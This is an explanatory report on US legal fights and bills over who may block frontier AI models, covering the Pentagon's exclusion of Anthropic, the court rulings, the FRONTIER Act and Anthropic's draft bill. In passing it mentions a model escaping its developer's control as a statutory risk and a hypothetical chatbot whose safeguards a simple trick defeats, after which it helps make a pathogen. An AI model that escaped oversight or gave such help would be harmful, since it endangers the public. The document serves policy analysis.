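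Because the matter was settled privately, nobody outside the talks can check whether Fable was dangerous, whether Anthropic's commitments fixed anything or whether Commerce would treat another company the same way. That makes it hard to rule out political motives. The day after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out, and Brown thought the order looked like payback. Sacks denied that it was. The request to OpenAI, which had reached its own deal with the Pentagon, is some evidence for the security explanation, although Anthropic received an order with a 90-minute deadline instead of a request.

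Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write guidelines if the federal government is going to decide when frontier models are available. Brown thinks it naive to expect neutral guidelines, because any power to block releases will invite favouritism. Rival bills in Congress nonetheless aim to set neutral rules.

### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude, the company's main family of models. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably and that existing surveillance law was not written with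 AI in mind.

Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

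The formal decision, dated 3 March, was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work, including as a subcontractor, but contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, from 2010 and 2018, which let him exclude suppliers who might compromise military systems. Neither law let him stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the public, so the courts never had to decide whether a model was safe to release. The litigation is still useful evidence of how quickly judges act against a government that says national security is at stake, and how much they trust its account.

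### Two suits on one day

Anthropic brought two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington. Its other claims went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after Anthropic sued |
|---|---|---|
| Lin temporarily blocks the President's and Hegseth's orders | 26 March | 17 |
| Appeals court refuses to pause the exclusion under the 2018 law | 8 April | 30 |
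| Appeals court hears arguments | 19 May | 71 |
| Lin's final ruling for Anthropic | 27 August | 171 |
| Appeals court upholds the exclusion | 25 September | 200 |

Lin's March order restored the situation before 27 February but did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. The government appealed without asking for an emergency pause. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), three judges compared the harm to each side without taking a view on who was right. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a war. They sped up the case because they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could not recover.

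That reasoning might not apply to a ban on release, which would affect every user of the model as well as the developer. The developer could also challenge the ban as a prior restraint.

### The finding of retaliation

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin found little evidence behind the Pentagon's decision. The whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

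Anthropic's executives said under oath that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down, and that a new version has to pass the Pentagon's own tests before it is installed. The government did not dispute this. It argued that any new model might contain hidden changes, but conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than other companies' AI. The only difference it still claimed was "trust", which it said it had lost partly because of Anthropic's hostile comments in the press.

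Government lawyers said that Hegseth would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this argument because officials had not acted as if they really feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant the company was essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about contract terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The White House later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

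The judge ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand and broken the 2010 law. She called the national security claim an "empty invocation" and said it was not a "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics." Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin could reach these conclusions without being an engineer, by noticing that the Pentagon had offered no evidence for a technical claim and had abandoned it when challenged. The Pentagon had also run its own tests on Claude, so it could have contradicted Anthropic's executives if they were wrong. A judge reviewing an order like the one against Fable would have a harder job if the company held most of the data.

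### The split appeals panel

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, said the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. But the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas said its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

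The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile or could switch Claude off remotely. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber." At the May hearing, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description would apply equally to every supplier's models.

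Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She inferred from the words around "manipulate," such as "sabotage," that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts. She thought the law did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Lawyers have made similar criticisms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) complained that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

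On free speech, the majority thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company wanted more regulation of AI. Lin had found the opposite motive for closely related decisions a month earlier. She relied heavily on Trump's and Hegseth's public posts, whereas the appeals court was reviewing a formal decision under a different statute. That explains some of the difference, but Lin was also more willing than the appeals court to look behind the government's stated reasons.

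The appeals court also excused the Pentagon for excluding Anthropic before hearing from it. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, after the exclusion took effect, and Hegseth rejected the company's response on 3 June. The majority held that urgency justified acting first, and that the lack of prior notice did no harm because Anthropic's later arguments failed anyway. If other courts agree, an AI agency could probably block a model before hearing from its developer. The developer would then be arguing with officials who had already publicly committed to the decision.

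### How the courts performed

In the first ruling, Lin blocked the government-wide ban 27 days after Trump announced it. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year if the full restrictions stood. Had Anthropic sued over Fable on 12 June and received a ruling as soon after filing, it would have come on 29 June, a day before Lutnick lifted the controls. Negotiation was about as fast as the quickest ruling Anthropic could reasonably have expected, and it carried less risk of losing.

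A final ruling takes much longer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Until the court acts, Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon work under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling protects its business with most other agencies unless a higher court overturns it.

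The judges look more independent than any official who took part in the two orders. Lin, a Biden appointee, ruled against a President and a Defense Secretary who had publicly attacked Anthropic. Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, sided with the government, but Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, did not. All four kept their jobs. Their disagreement shows that judges with secure jobs may still defer heavily to officials, especially during a war, and that a company's chances can depend on which judges hear its case.

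## Competing US bills on who may block a model

Two proposals before lawmakers would give the Commerce Department a way to stop AI models without relying on export controls. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days before a court could ordinarily review the decision. Anthropic's draft bill would leave the model in use until a federal judge ordered a halt.

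### What the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary do

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a federal law overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had prompted her to act. Their first version, a 269-page discussion draft, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is much shorter and overrides fewer state laws. It still reads as a bargain that trades a single national rule for a federal power to stop dangerous models.

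The power to block a model depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

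The Secretary may act if such a risk is "present or impending." Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the attack could be a year away. A developer would ask a court for a narrower reading.

In an emergency, the Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination. Normally the developer must first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why there is no time for it. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It can apply to everyone or only to certain users or uses, and it can cover training and internal use as well as sales. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

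A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model offline longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, staff must apply them to the model and attach the results. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time.

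The developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The developer can see everything the Secretary relied on. The Secretary bears the burden of proof but need only show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill does not define. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, who may therefore work for the person whose decision is under review.

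A new Under Secretary for AI Security would have the technical role. The Secretary would appoint this official and have to consult them about an order, but could overrule them whether they thought the model was safe or dangerous. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, along with any technical assessment, so lawmakers might notice an order that went against the staff's evidence. They would not automatically hear about a danger the Secretary decided to ignore.

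### When a judge would see the case

The developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington only after the Secretary issues a final order. The court must set a schedule within ten days. It can overturn an order that is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful, the usual lenient test for agency decisions. Suing does not suspend the order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer gets no ordinary court review if the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one. The June controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar ban under the Act could begin and end before any judge looked at the evidence. The Secretary could not simply repeat the ban, because a second provisional order on the same activity requires materially different facts.

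The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. The exception may not cover a company's claim that a particular order punished it for its opinions, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. Courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has shut out constitutional claims completely, so a judge might hear the claim anyway. If releasing a model counts as speech, the wait for a court would also be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*, which requires the government itself to go to court promptly.

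In return, no federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under the Act. A developer could sue at once over any other order issued on that ground. That might have given Anthropic a case in June, but the government could have replied that it was controlling exports to protect national security, which is a different ground. Because Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter contained no details of the danger, a judge would have had to work out the government's real reason.

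A company that ignored an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are much harsher than the European Commission's fines.

### The licensed evaluators

The Secretary could act without an outside evaluator, but would probably learn of most hidden dangers from one. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would have to hire an evaluator. Smaller frontier developers would still have to report serious incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe they had happened. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this is down from 15 days in the June draft.

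To get a licence, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise the Under Secretary on who should get or lose a licence. Their role would be modest, since they would judge the evaluators and not the models.

An evaluator could lose its licence for missing a serious weakness but would face no matching penalty for an honest false alarm, so the licensing rules encourage evaluators to report doubtful cases. However, the developer chooses and pays them, which gives them a commercial reason not to. Evaluators would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct. Immunity may persuade small non-profits to take on the work, but it also removes one reason to be careful.

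The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire a licensed evaluator. The emergency power has no such delay, so for perhaps the first 18 months the Secretary could suspend models without any licensed evaluator to provide evidence.

### From Anthropic's framework to its draft

Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June *Advanced AI Framework* that a government agency review developers' risk reports and outside evaluations. The agency could act if the tests were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

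The framework listed ways to keep the agency from abusing this power, including "court enforcement," under which the agency could impose these penalties only by winning a lawsuit. For imminent risks, Anthropic suggested either a fast-tracked lawsuit or a provisional ban, similar to an emergency wiretap, that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Anthropic's later draft bill kept the lawsuit and left out the provisional ban. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety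 Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would ask a judge of the Washington district court to suspend the model, and no other federal "department, agency, or officer" could do so.

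*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text. The findings section was empty, and penalties and some time limits were blank or in brackets. Under the draft, a judge could suspend a model for an initial 45 days, the same length as a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
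| Burden of proof | On the Secretary, at a hearing after the ban | On Commerce, before the ban |
| Weight a court gives to Commerce's judgement | Considerable | None |
| Evaluators | Licensed by Commerce | Self-certified and registered with Commerce |
| Computation that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |

Anthropic's draft is stricter than the FRONTIER Act in one respect. Its computing threshold is ten times lower and its revenue test is $500 million, so a company earning $1 billion a year would probably need an evaluator under the draft but not under the Act.

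### The backlash

Hashim, who writes for the AI newsletter Transformer, thought the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would then decide every question "without deference" to either. The June framework had suggested licensing and rating evaluators, and perhaps assigning them to developers at random, to keep them from competing on leniency, as Charlie Bullock predicted they would under the draft.

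Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised the list of harms the judge must consider as one-sided, also objected to the draft's limits on the states, which were meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. He concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than under existing law to get any court to block a model. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so Congress would have to pass another law as the technology changed. Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including rules on companies' security and on AI systems that speed up AI research.

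Anthropic has an interest in the court requirement, since its models are among those officials would want to block. It also has good reason to distrust officials. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought the company was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government being unable to enforce them on everyone. But a judge would protect every developer, including Anthropic's rivals.

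*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a public statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino called the power to halt a model "substantial" and wanted courts to guard against its abuse, but said the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared the procedure to laws on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He also said the draft would not replace export controls, which seems to conflict with its ban on any other official suspending a model.

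Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace safety law, under which the Labor Department asks a judge to stop an immediate danger. The judge can issue an order lasting up to five days before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz saw this as removing the danger first and arguing later, "with a fig leaf." He wanted a formal process that let the government stop a model immediately and let the developer challenge the decision quickly in court. In his view, the government could already stop a model immediately in practice, as the Fable order showed, but in "a terrible ad hoc fashion."

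*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws because its wording was "not precise enough." Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also thought the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion probably needed another look. He promised only to keep discussing who may block a model.

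On 7 December Amodei distanced himself from the draft. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Anthropic had apparently not published a new version by then.

### An evaluator finds a biological risk

Suppose an evaluator is testing a chatbot that millions of people use. On day 0, the evaluator finishes its assessment and concludes that a simple trick defeats the safeguards and that the chatbot then gives step-by-step help with making a pathogen. The developer disagrees with the result.

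Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have to refer the matter to the Secretary by day 3. The Secretary would not have to act on the referral or explain a decision to ignore it. State attorneys general who have signed up would receive a copy, but the Act would not let them suspend a model. The chatbot would therefore stay online by default.

If the Secretary acts on day 3 without warning the developer, the ban takes effect that day. The order must include a compliance timetable, but the bill sets no minimum period, so the developer might again get 90 minutes. At this point the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination, which could rest entirely on the evaluator's report.

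If the developer fixes the trick on day 5 and applies to have the ban lifted, the Secretary must answer by day 19, and must lift the ban if the fix meets the order's conditions. If the developer instead disputes the finding, it can ask for a hearing. If it applied for one on day 3, a decision would be due by day 33, and the ban would lapse on day 40 unless the Secretary issued a final order. If it waited until the last day to apply, the decision might not come until day 43, and the ban would lapse on day 48.

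Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator also has 72 hours to tell Commerce, but according to Politico, that period starts when the evaluator completes its assessment. An evaluator that noticed the problem in the second week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the period starts when the evaluator determines that the danger exists.

Commerce then has to write and file its own case, which might take until day 5. The chatbot stays online unless the developer withdraws it voluntarily, as many companies probably would. If the judge ruled as quickly as Lin did in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, the decision would come 17 days later, on day 22. The table assumes the slowest FRONTIER hearing.

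| Day | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluator reaches its conclusion | Evaluator completes its assessment |
| 3 | Referral, then a ban the same day | Evaluator reports to Commerce |
| 5 | Chatbot offline | Commerce asks a judge for a ban |
| 6 | Last day to send Congress the order | Chatbot online |
| 13 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing | Chatbot online |
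| 22 | Chatbot offline | Judge rules, and a 45-day ban can start |
| 43 | Last day for the hearing decision, after which a final order can start | Ban continues |
| 48 | Ban lapses if there is no final order | Ban continues |
| 67 | Final order may continue to day 133 | First ban ends |

A judge could also act sooner than day 22. Ordinary federal court rules allow a judge to issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side if serious harm would occur before that side could be heard. If the draft left that option open, Commerce might get an order on day 5, and the public would be exposed for only two days longer than under the FRONTIER Act. The final wording on emergencies would therefore matter more than whether an official or a judge issued the order.

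The two systems also require different proof. Before the ban, the Secretary needs only to conclude that the risk probably exists. At the hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence, and in court the developer must show that the decision was unreasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce must convince a generalist judge from the start. It would need experts to explain the test results, and the developer's experts could challenge that evidence, much as Microsoft's economist challenged the FTC's forecast in the Activision case.

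The finding could also be wrong, either because the evaluator misjudged how useful the chatbot's answers were or because somebody had already published the same instructions. The FRONTIER Act exempts information that is publicly available in a similar form, but it does not count another AI model as a public source. In June, Anthropic defended Fable partly by pointing out that rival models could do the same thing. That argument would not fit the Act's exemption, though a developer could still argue that help from a rival's public model is not the kind of secret "assistance" the definition requires.

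Suppose the chatbot earns $10 million a day. If the alarm is false and the hearing corrects it on day 33, the FRONTIER Act costs the developer 30 days of sales, or $300 million, without compensation. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge refuses the ban on day 22, and the developer pays only legal fees. If the alarm is real, the chatbot stays online for three days after the evaluator's finding under the FRONTIER Act and for 22 days under the draft. Copying a set of instructions takes far less than 22 days, so the longer delay might make the ban useless.

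### Other proposals in Washington

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. As leader of the Republican majority, Thune can decide when the Senate votes on it. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Newsquawk relayed a July report from Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that the senators had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

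According to Bot Mutiny, the Senate draft also faces opposition from some safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, who want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

A "kill switch" bill would give the power to block a model to the Department of Homeland Security instead of Commerce. Homeland Security already works on defending computer networks and does not have Commerce's job of promoting American industry, so it has less reason to be lenient with a large exporter. But the President can dismiss its Secretary too, so moving the power there would reduce the risk of capture by industry without making the gatekeeper any more independent of the White House.

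Another proposal would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. FINRA inspects firms, fines them and can expel them from the business. A similar body for AI could pay higher salaries than a government agency and would not need Congress to fund it. But it would rely on money from the companies it supervised, as the FDA does with its fees, and the problem would be worse in AI because only a handful of large companies develop frontier models.

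An industry-funded regulator would also face the courts. In 2024 the appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The judges thought letting a private body put a company out of business without government review was probably unconstitutional. A private AI regulator that wanted to block a model overnight would face the same objection, so a government official might have to approve the order first.

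In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a plan that goes well beyond his company's draft bill. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training before there was a model to release. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, somewhat like the waiting period before a large merger.

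Amodei's outline lets the government decide, while the leaked draft only lets it ask. Officials using the power over training would have to judge a model that was still changing. Amodei's interest is mixed, because strict rules would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors but would be easier to meet for a company that already has evaluators inside. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture."

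None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Of the two detailed texts, only the FRONTIER Act has been introduced in Congress. Politico's report did not say whether any lawmaker planned to introduce Anthropic's draft. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats have gained a majority.
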